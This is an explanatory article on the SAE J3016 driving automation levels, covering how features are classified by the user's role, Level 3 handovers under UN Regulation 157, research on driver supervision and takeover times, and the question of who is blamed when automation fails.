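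At Level 3, the car may stop in its lane if the fallback-ready user ignores a request to intervene for too long. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system. The levels don't cover it, so it doesn't turn a Level 3 feature into a Level 4 one.

The hardest case is a driver who collapses while driving manually. Gasser and colleagues describe a simple emergency assistant that steers and brakes to a stop without a full picture of the traffic, so it relies on other road users to avoid it. They also describe a gamma version that takes over completely until the car is safe. In their view, its control of the car differs from that of Levels 4 and 5 only in its objective.

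An emergency assistant that takes over when the driver collapses might steer around a parked van, follow an empty stretch of road and then pull onto the shoulder. It would be driving both between and across external events, so it would count as sustained under a literal reading of SAE's definition. SAE's reason for the definition supports the opposite conclusion, because the driver was responsible for the whole driving task when she set out, and the system was there only in case she became unable to perform it. This second reading fits J3016 better, since a person's role depends on what the system is designed to have her do, and this one isn't designed to let her stop driving. She was driving at Level 0 when she collapsed, and the assistant wouldn't entitle the manufacturer to sell the car as Level 4, however well it drove to the shoulder.

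## How to classify a driving feature by role

Classifying a driving feature means identifying which feature is on at a particular moment, then answering up to five questions about what its designers expect the system and the user to do. The answers come from design documents and the owner's manual, because the car's behaviour on the road isn't enough to determine them.

The procedure comes from the 2021 edition of J3016, which SAE International replaced in September 2026. The new edition keeps the six levels and the definition of a role, and still applies the levels to the feature that is on. It also gives plainer descriptions of the levels, but SAE warns that these are not the definitions. Anyone drafting a rule or a contract should check the wording in the new edition.

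### Start with the feature

A level doesn't fully describe a feature, because it leaves out the conditions in which the feature works. SAE International calls the combination of a level and an operational design domain a "usage specification". Examples are "Level 3, in heavy traffic on designated motorways" and "Level 4, at low speed in certain city centres". If the same computer and cameras steer under the driver's supervision at 70 miles per hour and do all the driving in a traffic jam, the car has two features, because both the level and the conditions differ.

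Roles and conditions are independent. Adaptive cruise control might work only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds, and the driver's role would be the same. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, describes the level and the domain together as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do. "Level 4" without a domain is a vague promise, because it could refer to valet parking in one garage or a taxi service across a city.

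A single domain may combine many conditions, such as dry weather, daylight and a divided road. The feature works as designed only when all of them hold.

Features also differ in how much of a trip they cover:

| Extent | Examples from J3016 |
| --- | --- |
| One manoeuvre | Parallel parking (Level 1 if the driver works the pedals, Level 2 if she only supervises); overtaking a slower vehicle on a highway (Level 3) |
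| Part of a trip, with a person driving the rest | Adaptive cruise control (Level 1); a traffic-jam feature (Level 3); automated parking (Level 4) |
| A whole trip | A ride-hailing vehicle within a fixed area (Level 4); a car that its owner sends to the airport to fetch her family (Level 5) |

A feature's level doesn't depend on how much of a journey it is used for. A Level 4 feature might only park the car, while a Level 2 feature might be on for five hours of a six-hour journey.

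### One car on one trip

SAE International's example of a car with features at Levels 1 to 4 shows how a person's role can change during a drive. Suppose its owner takes it to a shopping centre:

| Stretch | Feature that is on | Level | Her role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local streets | None | 0 | Driver, doing everything |
| Main road | Adaptive cruise control | 1 | Driver, steering, watching the road and supervising the car's speed |
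| Motorway, flowing freely | Highway assistant | 2 | Driver, watching the road and supervising both steering and speed |
| Motorway, in a jam | Traffic-jam feature | 3 | Fallback-ready user |
| Motorway after the jam, then local streets | None | 0 | Driver, doing everything |
| Car park | Automated valet parking | 4 | Dispatcher, with no part in the driving |

Her duties change five times, though the equipment in the car stays the same. When the jam clears, the Level 3 feature is about to leave its domain, so it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. She takes over, becomes the driver again, and is at Level 0 until she switches on another feature.

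SAE calls a driver who gets out at a car park and sends the car to find a space a dispatcher, because she is outside the car. Someone who stays inside while a Level 4 feature drives is a passenger. Neither has to drive or respond to an alert.

In SAE's example, the features come on one after another. But some cars offer adaptive cruise control and lane centring as separate Level 1 features that a driver can use at the same time. It seems sensible to classify this combined use as Level 2, because the system is then both steering and controlling the speed, which the definition of Level 1 excludes.

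A vehicle can reasonably have a level of its own only if it is designed to operate without a driver on every trip, like a campus shuttle without pedals or a steering wheel. Its level is then effectively the same as its feature's, even if a mechanic occasionally drives it around the depot. A car that can make whole trips without a driver doesn't qualify if its owner can also choose to drive it.

### The five questions

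The classifier first checks that the feature is sustained, which rules out emergency braking and other momentary interventions. J3016 then has five criteria, which work as questions in a fixed order:

| Question about the system | If no | If yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Does it steer or control the speed? | Level 0 | Continue |
| 2. Does it do both at the same time? | Level 1 | Continue |
| 3. Does it also watch the road and respond to what happens there? | Level 2 | Continue |
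| 4. Does it also perform the fallback? | Level 3 | Continue |
| 5. Does it have a limited operational design domain? | Level 5 | Level 4 |

The questions about steering and speed are usually easy. The answers show how much physical control the driver hands over, but she has to watch the road at both Level 1 and Level 2.

The third question is whether the designers have left anything for the driver to notice. It is worded this way because even Level 2 features detect some things. If the manual tells the driver to look out for debris or stopped vehicles, she is still driving and the feature is Level 2.

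The fourth question determines whether anyone has to be ready to take over. The presence of an alert doesn't answer it. Assembly Magazine noted when the 2021 edition came out that some Level 4 features alert people in the vehicle, and some Level 3 features can perform the fallback in certain cases. *Driving Automation Definitions* separates the two levels by the reason for the alert. At Level 3, safety depends on the person driving when prompted, whereas at Level 4 she has to drive only if she wants to reach her destination. It therefore helps to ask what the design relies on if nobody responds to the alert.

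The fifth question is only about limits that come from the design, so a system that could drive on every road in the United States would still be Level 5 if it stayed out of Canada for purely legal or business reasons.

The classifier stops at the first answer that gives a level, so a Level 2 feature that stops the car for an unresponsive driver never reaches the fourth question.

Carmakers helped develop a similar method in a research project that began in 2013. SAE International's slides about the project list six participants, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen. According to the *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report*, the researchers chose example features and sought a description of each characteristic that separates the levels before classifying the features. A carmaker can get those descriptions from its own engineers, but an outsider usually has to rely on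 the manual and the company's public statements. If those sources don't answer one of the questions, the outsider should leave the level open.

### Four hard cases

A feature that can usually stop itself safely is Level 3, not Level 4, if it relies on a person to take over when it can't. Suppose that when a sensor fails, a feature pulls onto the shoulder if there is a clear one, and otherwise prompts the person to take over. Even if it can stop safely by itself after 98 of every 100 failures, the person doesn't know in advance whether the next failure will be one of the other two, so she has to be ready for the whole drive.

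The manufacturer might be able to offer a Level 4 feature with the same technology by limiting it to roads that always have a clear shoulder. If the system could handle every failure there without help, nobody would have to be ready to take over.

The boundary between the two levels is less sharp than this suggests. A Level 4 system may sometimes perform the fallback by stopping in its lane, and a car with a Level 3 feature may stop in what looks like the same way if its user ignores a request to intervene. The difference is that the Level 4 designers planned the stop as the response, while the Level 3 designers relied on the user to respond. J3016 doesn't specify how safe a stop has to be, so a manufacturer could claim Level 4 for a system that stops rather unsafely.

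While a developer is still finding out whether a Level 4 prototype works, a test driver watches the road and corrects the system, just as a driver does at Level 2. SAE International still classifies the prototype's feature as Level 4, because the level depends on the design intended for production, which doesn't include a test driver.

If having a test driver made a prototype Level 2, companies could easily avoid regulation. Streetsblog SF's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion piece, uses the term "level two loophole" for a company's claim that the Level 3, 4 or 5 system it is testing is only Level 2 because a person is supervising it. SAE's rule formally excludes this claim, but it also means that a prototype's level doesn't define the test driver's duties, so her employer or the law has to set them out separately.

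A Level 3 feature is still Level 3 if its user falls asleep. SAE defines a fallback-ready user as someone who is receptive to requests to intervene, which a sleeping person isn't. But roles depend on the feature's design, so the user still has the fallback-ready role.

While a Level 4 motorway feature is on, a person asleep behind the wheel is a passenger and isn't neglecting any duty. The system may alert her before the motorway ends, since she will have to drive the rest of the way. If she doesn't wake up, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, as its designers intended.

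**A system that sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback** is Level 3, even if it needs that person on only one trip in a thousand, because someone has to be ready on every trip. The fallback-ready user can be somewhere else, so any people in the vehicle may have nothing to do.

Classifying a feature that has remote support requires knowing what the remote person does. SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which a person brakes or steers in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person gives the system information or advice. For example, a Level 4 vehicle may stop because a large object is in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle is still Level 4 because the system did all the driving and had already stopped safely.

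Remote driving doesn't always make a feature Level 3 either. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 4 delivery vehicle breaks down on a campus and parks at the side of the road, and a remote driver then brings it back to its yard. The system had already completed the fallback, so the design didn't rely on the remote driver to do it.

### Why a test can't settle the level

SAE International says that levels are "assigned, rather than measured". A feature's level depends on who is supposed to respond in each situation, including situations that never came up in a road test. Suppose two cars each drive 10,000 miles on motorways without making a mistake or meeting any debris. The first car's designers expected the driver to spot debris, and the second car's designers expected the system to do it. The two driving records are identical, but the first car's feature is Level 2 and the second car's may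 be Level 3.

Fallback is even harder to test. To confirm that a feature is Level 4, testers would have to show that it can handle every relevant failure everywhere in its domain. They could cut the power to one sensor on a dry road, but other failures and other combinations of weather and traffic would always remain untested.

Tests can still count against a manufacturer's claim about a feature's level. If a supposedly Level 4 feature repeatedly drove into barriers unless someone took the wheel, it would be reasonable to doubt that its designers had ever given it the whole job. SAE says that poor performance doesn't "automatically" change the level, but it doesn't say how much evidence would show that the manufacturer had assigned the wrong level rather than built a bad Level 4 feature.

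One objection to classifying features by role is that it lets manufacturers choose their own labels, and they have reasons to mislabel in both directions. A company may claim Level 2 for a more automated system to avoid regulation, or present a Level 2 system as more automated to impress customers. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, warns in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur whether a vehicle has supervised Level 2 automation or a driverless Level 4 system. He thinks this is dangerous because drivers who overestimate the automation may stop paying attention.

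A manufacturer's claim about design intent can be checked against the design and the instructions to the user. If the manufacturer advertises that a car drives itself but instructs the driver in the manual to keep watching the road, the feature is Level 2. A Level 4 claim is doubtful if the engineers can't say what the system does when its main power supply fails. Customers can check a claim to some extent, but an investigator with access to internal documents can do so much more thoroughly.

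### Why there is no Level 2.5

The levels are mutually exclusive. A feature can't be both Level 3 and Level 4, because it either performs the fallback whenever necessary or relies on a person to do so at least some of the time.

SAE also rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 and terms such as "partial Level 4". The levels are categories, and a person couldn't tell what to do from a number between two of them. At "Level 2.5", she might have to watch the road only some of the time, but she couldn't tell from the number when.

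This strictness means very different features share a level. One Level 2 feature may only keep a car in its lane on a motorway, while another stops at traffic lights and turns left across oncoming traffic. Carmakers and journalists often call the more capable kind "Level 2+". Koopman dismissed this as a made-up marketing term in 2022, but his *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) argues for defining it officially.

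Under Koopman's definition, a Level 2+ feature meets the requirements for Level 2 and can also move from one road to another at an intersection or interchange. Being able to take an exit ramp would make a Level 2 feature Level 2+, but being able to change lanes would not. Legislators would regulate Level 2+ features like Level 3 features.

Koopman accepts that J3016 forbids the term but points out that people use it anyway, without agreeing on what it means. Koopman's main argument is that a person can't be expected to watch closely for hours while a car drives almost perfectly, and that this gets harder as the car gets better. Supervision is also harder at junctions. A driver waiting to turn left may not know that her car has misjudged a gap until it starts to move, leaving her very little time to brake. Koopman concludes that the car should keep itself safe until the driver has had time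 to re-engage, perhaps for 10 or 30 seconds, which is closer to what Level 3 requires.

This is a good argument for regulating such features more strictly, but a weaker one for adding a level. Koopman's dividing line is whether the car can turn at an intersection, which is a capability, and the driver's role is the same on both sides of it. A legislature could apply stricter rules to "Level 2 features that can turn at intersections" without changing the scale, but it would need better evidence about where to draw the line. Koopman mentions crashes but doesn't compare crash rates for the two kinds of feature, and wrote in 2022 that the public data weren't good enough to calculate such rates reliably.

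SAE hasn't adopted the proposal, since the scope of the September 2026 edition lists only Levels 0 to 5. The wider dispute about very capable Level 2 systems will probably continue, because a clear definition of the driver's role doesn't show that a driver can perform it.

### Common errors

Many mistakes come from reading the levels as grades for how well a car drives itself. Jalopnik's *Lots Of People Seem To Completely Misunderstand The Autonomy Levels* tries to correct this misunderstanding. Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that SAE wrote J3016 for technical experts, but journalists and the public use it too.

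**Labelling the car.** A level describes a feature, so it is a mistake to attach one to a model name, as in "the new saloon is Level 3". SAE International recommends "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" for a car that has a Level 3 automated driving system (ADS) and "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle" for one that is using it. These phrases are clumsy, and it is usually clearer to name the feature and say where it works. The same mistake is possible with AI agents, whose modes correspond to a car's features, if one level is given to the whole agent.

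**Labelling by hardware.** This means assigning a level based on sensors, computing power or a software version, without considering what the person has to do. For example, someone might say, "It has lidar, so it must be at least Level 3" (lidar measures distances with lasers). Better sensors may allow a manufacturer to give the system more of the driving, but they don't show that the manufacturer has done so. The car on the shopping trip may use much of the same equipment for all four of its features.

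One drive doesn't change a feature's level, because the level depends on the role the feature was designed to give its user. A Level 2 feature that drives across town without a correction is still Level 2, not Level 4, because its designers were relying on the driver to watch the road. Similarly, a robotaxi that gets stuck behind a delivery van and waits for remote advice doesn't become Level 2, because nobody was supposed to be supervising it. A manufacturer can change a feature's level by redesigning it and giving the user a different role, for example through a software update that comes with new instructions.

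## What the person must do: supervise or stay ready to take over

While a Level 1 or 2 feature is on, the person in the driver's seat must supervise, which means watching the road and the feature and correcting problems without waiting for an alert. At Level 3 she can turn her attention to something else, but she must stay receptive enough to notice an alert or an obvious breakdown and take over.

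### Supervising

SAE International defines supervising as monitoring a feature's performance, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing the rest of the driving. The driver must also decide when using the feature is appropriate, and must take back the whole driving task immediately if necessary.

Supervising includes watching for faults in the car. If a faulty brake pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic, a driver using a Level 2 feature has to notice the drift and either correct it or switch the feature off. A Level 4 system would have to detect and correct the drift itself.

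SAE accepts that a supervising driver will sometimes glance away from the road, as drivers always have, to read a sign or tune the radio. She can also supervise from outside the car. One of SAE's Level 2 examples is a parking feature that works while she holds down a button on the key fob. If a dog walks into the car's path, she lets go of the button and the car stops.

The difficult part is judging when to step in. Suppose a driver at 110 km/h sees a queue ahead, and her driving feature usually slows the car for queues. If she always brakes first, she gets little use out of the feature. If she waits two seconds to see whether it reacts, the car travels another 61 metres. A driver without the feature never faces this choice, but someone watching an AI agent might.

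The judgement becomes harder when the feature also chooses the manoeuvres. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (European Transport Safety Council, 2026) reports that a UN working party endorsed rules in January 2026 that let supervised features overtake without the driver's confirmation, and that drivers may have their hands off the wheel on motorways while this happens. The driver is still responsible under the UN regulation for such features, published on EUR-Lex. She must now judge whether the car has a good reason to change lanes as well as whether it is doing so safely.

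### Staying receptive

SAE explains receptivity with the example of a fire alarm. People notice a fire alarm when it goes off, even if they haven't been monitoring it. In the same way, a fallback-ready user at Level 3 can respond to a request to intervene without having watched the road.

The user must also respond to evident failures in the vehicle, with or without an alert. SAE shows the limits of this duty with two examples. In the first, the left front tyre bursts in slow traffic and the car pulls hard to the left. The user feels this, takes over and steers onto the shoulder. In the second, the glass falls out of the left door mirror on a free-flowing highway. She doesn't notice and isn't expected to, because the failure isn't apparent and doesn't affect how the system drives.

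The table compares the two duties. SAE discusses the mirror only at Level 3, so the Level 2 entry for it is inferred from the driver's role.

| Event | Driver supervising at Level 2 | Fallback-ready user at Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ladder is lying in the lane | Must see it and make sure the car avoids it | No duty, because the system has to respond |
| A sensor fails | Must take over at once if the feature cuts out | Must take over when asked, while the system keeps driving for several seconds |
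| A front tyre bursts | Must respond | Must respond, with or without a request |
| The glass falls out of a door mirror | Should notice when she next checks the mirror | No duty |

To be receptive, SAE's fallback-ready user must also be qualified and able to drive, and must be in the driver's seat if she is in the vehicle. She can't be drunk, though she may be able to read a book.

Koopman's *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021) notes that, contrary to a common misconception, a Level 3 user isn't supposed to spot objects the system misses while it is working properly. But Koopman doubts that people will reliably notice evident failures, because what is evident to an automotive engineer may mean nothing to an ordinary driver. Some people drive on a completely flat tyre without realising, and someone absorbed in a film seems even less likely to notice. The burst tyre is therefore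 an easy case, because it pulls at the whole car.

### How a Level 3 handover works

J3016 says that a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request to intervene. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is more precise. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply it, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

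The regulation calls a request to intervene a "transition demand". A handover goes as follows:

1. **The system recognises that it has to hand over.** If it knows about the reason in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough to be able to stop before that point if nobody responds. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.
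2. **It alerts the user.** She gets a visual signal together with a sound, a vibration or both. Any film or game on the car's own screens stops automatically. The system keeps driving and may slow down.
3. **After 4 seconds at most, the warning escalates.** If the car is moving, it must now include something she can feel, such as a vibrating seat or a jolt of the brakes.
4. **She takes over.** One way is to take hold of the steering wheel, but the system switches off in response only if it can confirm that she is attentive, for example from the direction of her gaze. It may not hand over to another feature that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so she is driving at Level 0.
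5. **If she hasn't responded, the system begins to stop the car.** It may not begin earlier than 10 seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s². It heads for the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be the shoulder or its own lane. She can still take over during this manoeuvre.
6. **The car stays where it stopped.** The system switches off, and the car doesn't move again until someone drives it. The user can't reactivate the system until she has restarted the car.

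A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in the first 10 seconds after a takeover request if it doesn't slow down, then about 160 metres more while braking at 4 m/s². It stops 19 seconds after the request. At 60 km/h, it needs about 200 metres and 14 seconds to stop.

Regulation 157 also requires the system to check that the user is available before she is needed. The system must ask her to take over if she unbuckles her seat belt or is out of her seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns her, and if the warning has no effect for 15 seconds, it asks her to take over. Someone who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, if the system uses all the time allowed for the checks and begins the stop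 as early as allowed, 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, that is about 2 kilometres.

These times come from the version that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four later supplements, on matters such as data recording and lane changes, without mentioning any change to the handover times. A fifth supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt systems approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

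That broader regulation, number 185, isn't yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months from 30 July to object. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC proposed changes to its handover rules. If the user isn't suitably engaged when the time for the handover runs out, the system would have to abandon it and bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The car would also have to escalate its warnings and suspend any films or games it provides. Regulation 157 already has similar rules.

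### Can people supervise?

Long before cars could steer themselves, research showed that people are bad at watching for rare events. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed roughly one in six in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

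A driver supervising a reliable feature has as little to do as someone watching a blank clock, though the road is more interesting. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested what happens when such a feature fails. Drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the system didn't respond. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it.

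Some of these drivers had received reminders to pay attention, and some explicit instructions about the system's limits. The reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but the drivers still expected the car to deal with the object. Watching is only part of supervising, and they didn't judge that they had to act. This is a serious problem for any monitoring system that checks only a driver's eyes and hands.

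Drivers also learn to satisfy the monitoring. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported on 14 people who drove a Tesla for a month and had not used its Autopilot feature before. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. After the first week, they let warnings escalate much less often. But the longer they used Autopilot, the sooner they stopped paying attention again after a warning ended. The sample is small, and the study can't show how many crashes this caused, but it shows that fewer escalated warnings don't necessarily mean better supervision.

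Most of the driver monitoring that carmakers provide is weak. In March 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including how well they check the driver's attention and how they respond when she ignores an alert. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Under J3016, this monitoring is optional. Koopman argues that a Level 2 feature needs effective monitoring to be safe, but wrote in 2021 that it was still unclear whether tracking drivers' eyes and faces would work on a large scale.

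Crash investigations show the same problem. In 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2020 that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. It also found that sensing whether drivers turn the wheel is a poor way to monitor their attention. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it described 59 crashes in which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least 5 seconds, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least 10.

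Crash investigations can't show how often drivers supervise well, because they leave out the trips on which drivers caught the car's mistakes. Still, together with the experiments, the crashes are good evidence that many people will not supervise a reliable feature for long periods as well as the role requires, and J3016 doesn't claim that they will.

### Can people take over in time?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Take-over time is usually measured from a request to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first action at the wheel or pedals. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than 1 second to nearly 20.

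People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the alert was a sound or vibration rather than only a light. They were slower if they had been looking at another task or holding a device. Drivers tend to take longer when they have more time, so the average take-over time isn't a fixed human limit.

A safety rule has to work for slow drivers too, so an average of 2.7 seconds doesn't show that a limit of 10 seconds is long enough. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator study in which 26 drivers were asked to take over when there was no emergency. They took from about 2 to 26 seconds, and from about 3 to 29 seconds if they had been reading. Some of the slow drivers could no doubt have hurried, but a system that began to stop after 10 seconds would have done so before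 some of them had responded.

A driver can also take the wheel before she is ready to drive well. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their steering. A driver who takes over in 3 seconds counts as fast in the statistics, although she may not yet know what is in the next lane. The gaze check in Regulation 157 ensures that she is looking, but it can't confirm that she understands what she sees.

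Most of this research took place in simulators, with people who knew that something was likely to happen. It is weak evidence about someone who has used a Level 3 feature every day for two years and has never had to respond to an urgent request. That person would probably do worse than the published averages.

### What if the user can't respond in time?

In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2019) argue that the definition of Level 3 is flawed because it relies on the user to respond appropriately to a request to take over, even though she may not be able to do so in time. They discuss ways to improve the definition so that safety doesn't depend entirely on her response. Sheridan also co-wrote the ten-level scale of 1978.

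SAE International's J3016 says that a Level 3 system will issue its request early enough for the user to respond appropriately. If the request comes too late for any ordinary driver, the system has failed. However, J3016 doesn't specify which users must be able to respond in that time. Six seconds might be enough for the average driver but too little for one in ten. The definition also gives no time for evident failures, which may come without a request.

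How well the critique holds up depends on what has gone wrong:

- **The user is slow, but the system still works.** J3016 says only that a vehicle may have a strategy for stopping if she doesn't respond. A bare Level 3 feature could therefore leave nobody in charge of the car, and Inagaki and Sheridan are right to object. Regulation 157 closes this gap by requiring the system to stop the car.
- **The system itself fails badly.** Under Regulation 157 it may start to stop the car immediately, but the regulation accepts that it may no longer be able to meet all the requirements. It then has to aim for a safe handover. The user may be needed most urgently when she has the least time.
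- **Part of the car breaks and the system doesn't detect it.** The user may get no request. If she doesn't recognise the failure, no time limit will help her.

As Koopman points out, a system that can reach a minimal risk condition every time, whatever the user does, is by definition Level 4. A Level 3 system therefore always depends to some extent on the user's response.

As a compromise, the car stops if the user doesn't respond, though not necessarily somewhere safe. Koopman thought in 2021 that stopping in the lane might be acceptable in a slow traffic jam, the only situation in which Regulation 157 then allowed these systems to drive. The regulation now permits speeds of up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the system must be able to change lanes while coming to a stop. This makes the car more likely to reach the shoulder, but there may be no shoulder or no gap in the traffic.

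Inagaki and Sheridan's critique is therefore a good reason not to allow features that meet only the minimum for Level 3, but a weaker reason to change the definition. Manufacturers can build a system that drives but sometimes needs a person to take over, so a classification should have a name for such a system even if nobody should sell one.

### Who gets the blame

A manufacturer can assign people a role that they perform badly. Someone who says "the driver was responsible for supervising" may be correctly describing the feature's design, but that doesn't establish whether the design was reasonable.

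*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such a role can shift blame onto the person who holds it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame when an automated system she had little control over fails, and this protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand and stalled the aircraft. The pilots received much of the blame, although the automation had helped put them in a situation they were poorly prepared for.

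A fallback-ready user could easily end up in the same position. Suppose she needs 14 seconds to understand what is happening, and the car hits something after 12. Regulation 157 requires the car to record its interactions with the driver, so the data would show that she received a request and didn't respond, but not whether 12 seconds was a reasonable time to give her. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, but that still leaves responsibility for the seconds around the handover in dispute.

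According to SAE, J3016 describes roles without endorsing them. The levels are "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and technical rather than legal, although some lawmakers have based legal duties on them. Calling a feature Level 3 doesn't mean the person deserves blame if she fails to take over.

This is a sound defence of the classification. Stating the role clearly helps even critics, because they can see exactly what the manufacturer is relying on people to do, and therefore what to ask the manufacturer to prove.

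Under J3016, the manufacturer decides what a driving feature requires of its user, so it can't defend itself by saying the user's limitations were a surprise. If the evidence shows that many people won't notice a hazard or can't take over in the time allowed, the manufacturer should change the design, even if every instruction in the manual is clear.

Elish's idea also has limits, since a person in a badly designed role may still neglect it. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the test driver had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its test drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency, which had become a greater risk when the company cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to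 endangerment in 2023.

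## Why a capable system can be Level 2 and a simple shuttle Level 4

Tesla's supervised driving software can take a car across San Francisco, through junctions and past roadworks, but it is Level 2 because it is designed to have a driver watching the road. An airport shuttle that runs back and forth along an enclosed track is Level 4 because it is designed to run without anyone watching. How capable a system must be depends on both its role and where it has to drive, but the level hardly reflects where it drives.

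### Two axes in one number

SAE International treats roles and conditions as independent, but combines them into one set of levels for simplicity. The conditions affect only the distinction between Level 4 and Level 5.

Enclosed shuttles and people movers have operated at Level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed course, barriers keep everything else off it, and the weather doesn't affect them. A fairly simple control system can do all the driving and stop safely if something breaks. SAE contrasts them with a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, which needs far more ability despite its lower level.

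An engineer can therefore reach a higher level by improving the system or shrinking the domain. The same is true of AI agents. An agent that only renames files in a test folder might safely run unattended, while a much more capable one with access to a company's bank account might need a person to approve each payment.

A narrow domain doesn't prove that a system is weak, either. The vehicle may limit the domain, since a bus built for low speeds can't use a motorway however good its software is. J3016 also mentions business reasons, such as revenue and risk management. A robotaxi company might leave out a suburb because too few people there would pay for rides.

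The domain matters most to people who can't drive. SAE warns against calling a low-speed Level 4 vehicle in a city centre "fully automated", because it can't take them anywhere else. Only a Level 5 vehicle could meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for someone who drives.

### A car and a campus shuttle

Tesla sells its driving software to American car owners as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). On its product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla promises that the software can drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, but adds that it doesn't replace the driver. In Europe, Tesla renamed the software Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026).

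One Uber driver in San Francisco estimates that he relies on Tesla's Full Self-Driving about 95% of the time, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*. On a trip in 2026, his car drove through neighbourhood streets, passed a construction zone, climbed Twin Peaks and parked. Owners can choose from five driving styles, from "sloth" to "Mad Max", which change how the car behaves in traffic but not the driver's role.

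The EZ10, made by the French company EasyMile, is a small electric bus without a steering wheel or pedals. In November 2021 EasyMile announced that France had authorised the bus to run at Level 4 on a public road on a medical campus in Toulouse, with no attendant on board.

| | Tesla's supervised software, late 2026 | EZ10 shuttle in Toulouse, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level | 2 | 4 |
| Speed | Up to motorway speeds | About the pace of a bicycle |
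| Roads | City streets, motorways and neighbourhood roads | One short fixed route, shared with other traffic |
| Weather | Works in some bad weather, but the driver must judge whether to use it | Limited, since heavy rain or snow can stop shuttles of this kind |
| Human duty | Watch the road throughout and correct the car | None for the passengers |
| Fallback | Driver | Shuttle, usually by stopping |
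| Known performance | One major collision per 5.3 million miles, with drivers supervising | Too few miles for a useful crash rate |

Tesla counted 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. This figure reflects the software and its drivers together. It leaves out collisions that drivers prevented by braking in time, so it can't show how the software would perform alone.

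A system can seem almost perfect to each of its owners and still need supervision. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose, using invented figures, that each subscriber drove 5,000 miles a year with the software on, and that it made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. Each driver would have to catch an average of one mistake every two years, but together they would have to catch 870,000 a year.

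The shuttle's job is easier mainly because it is slow. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² stops in about 4 metres from 20 km/h, but needs about 160 metres from 130 km/h. The shuttle can respond to almost anything it can't interpret by stopping, which would be dangerous on a motorway.

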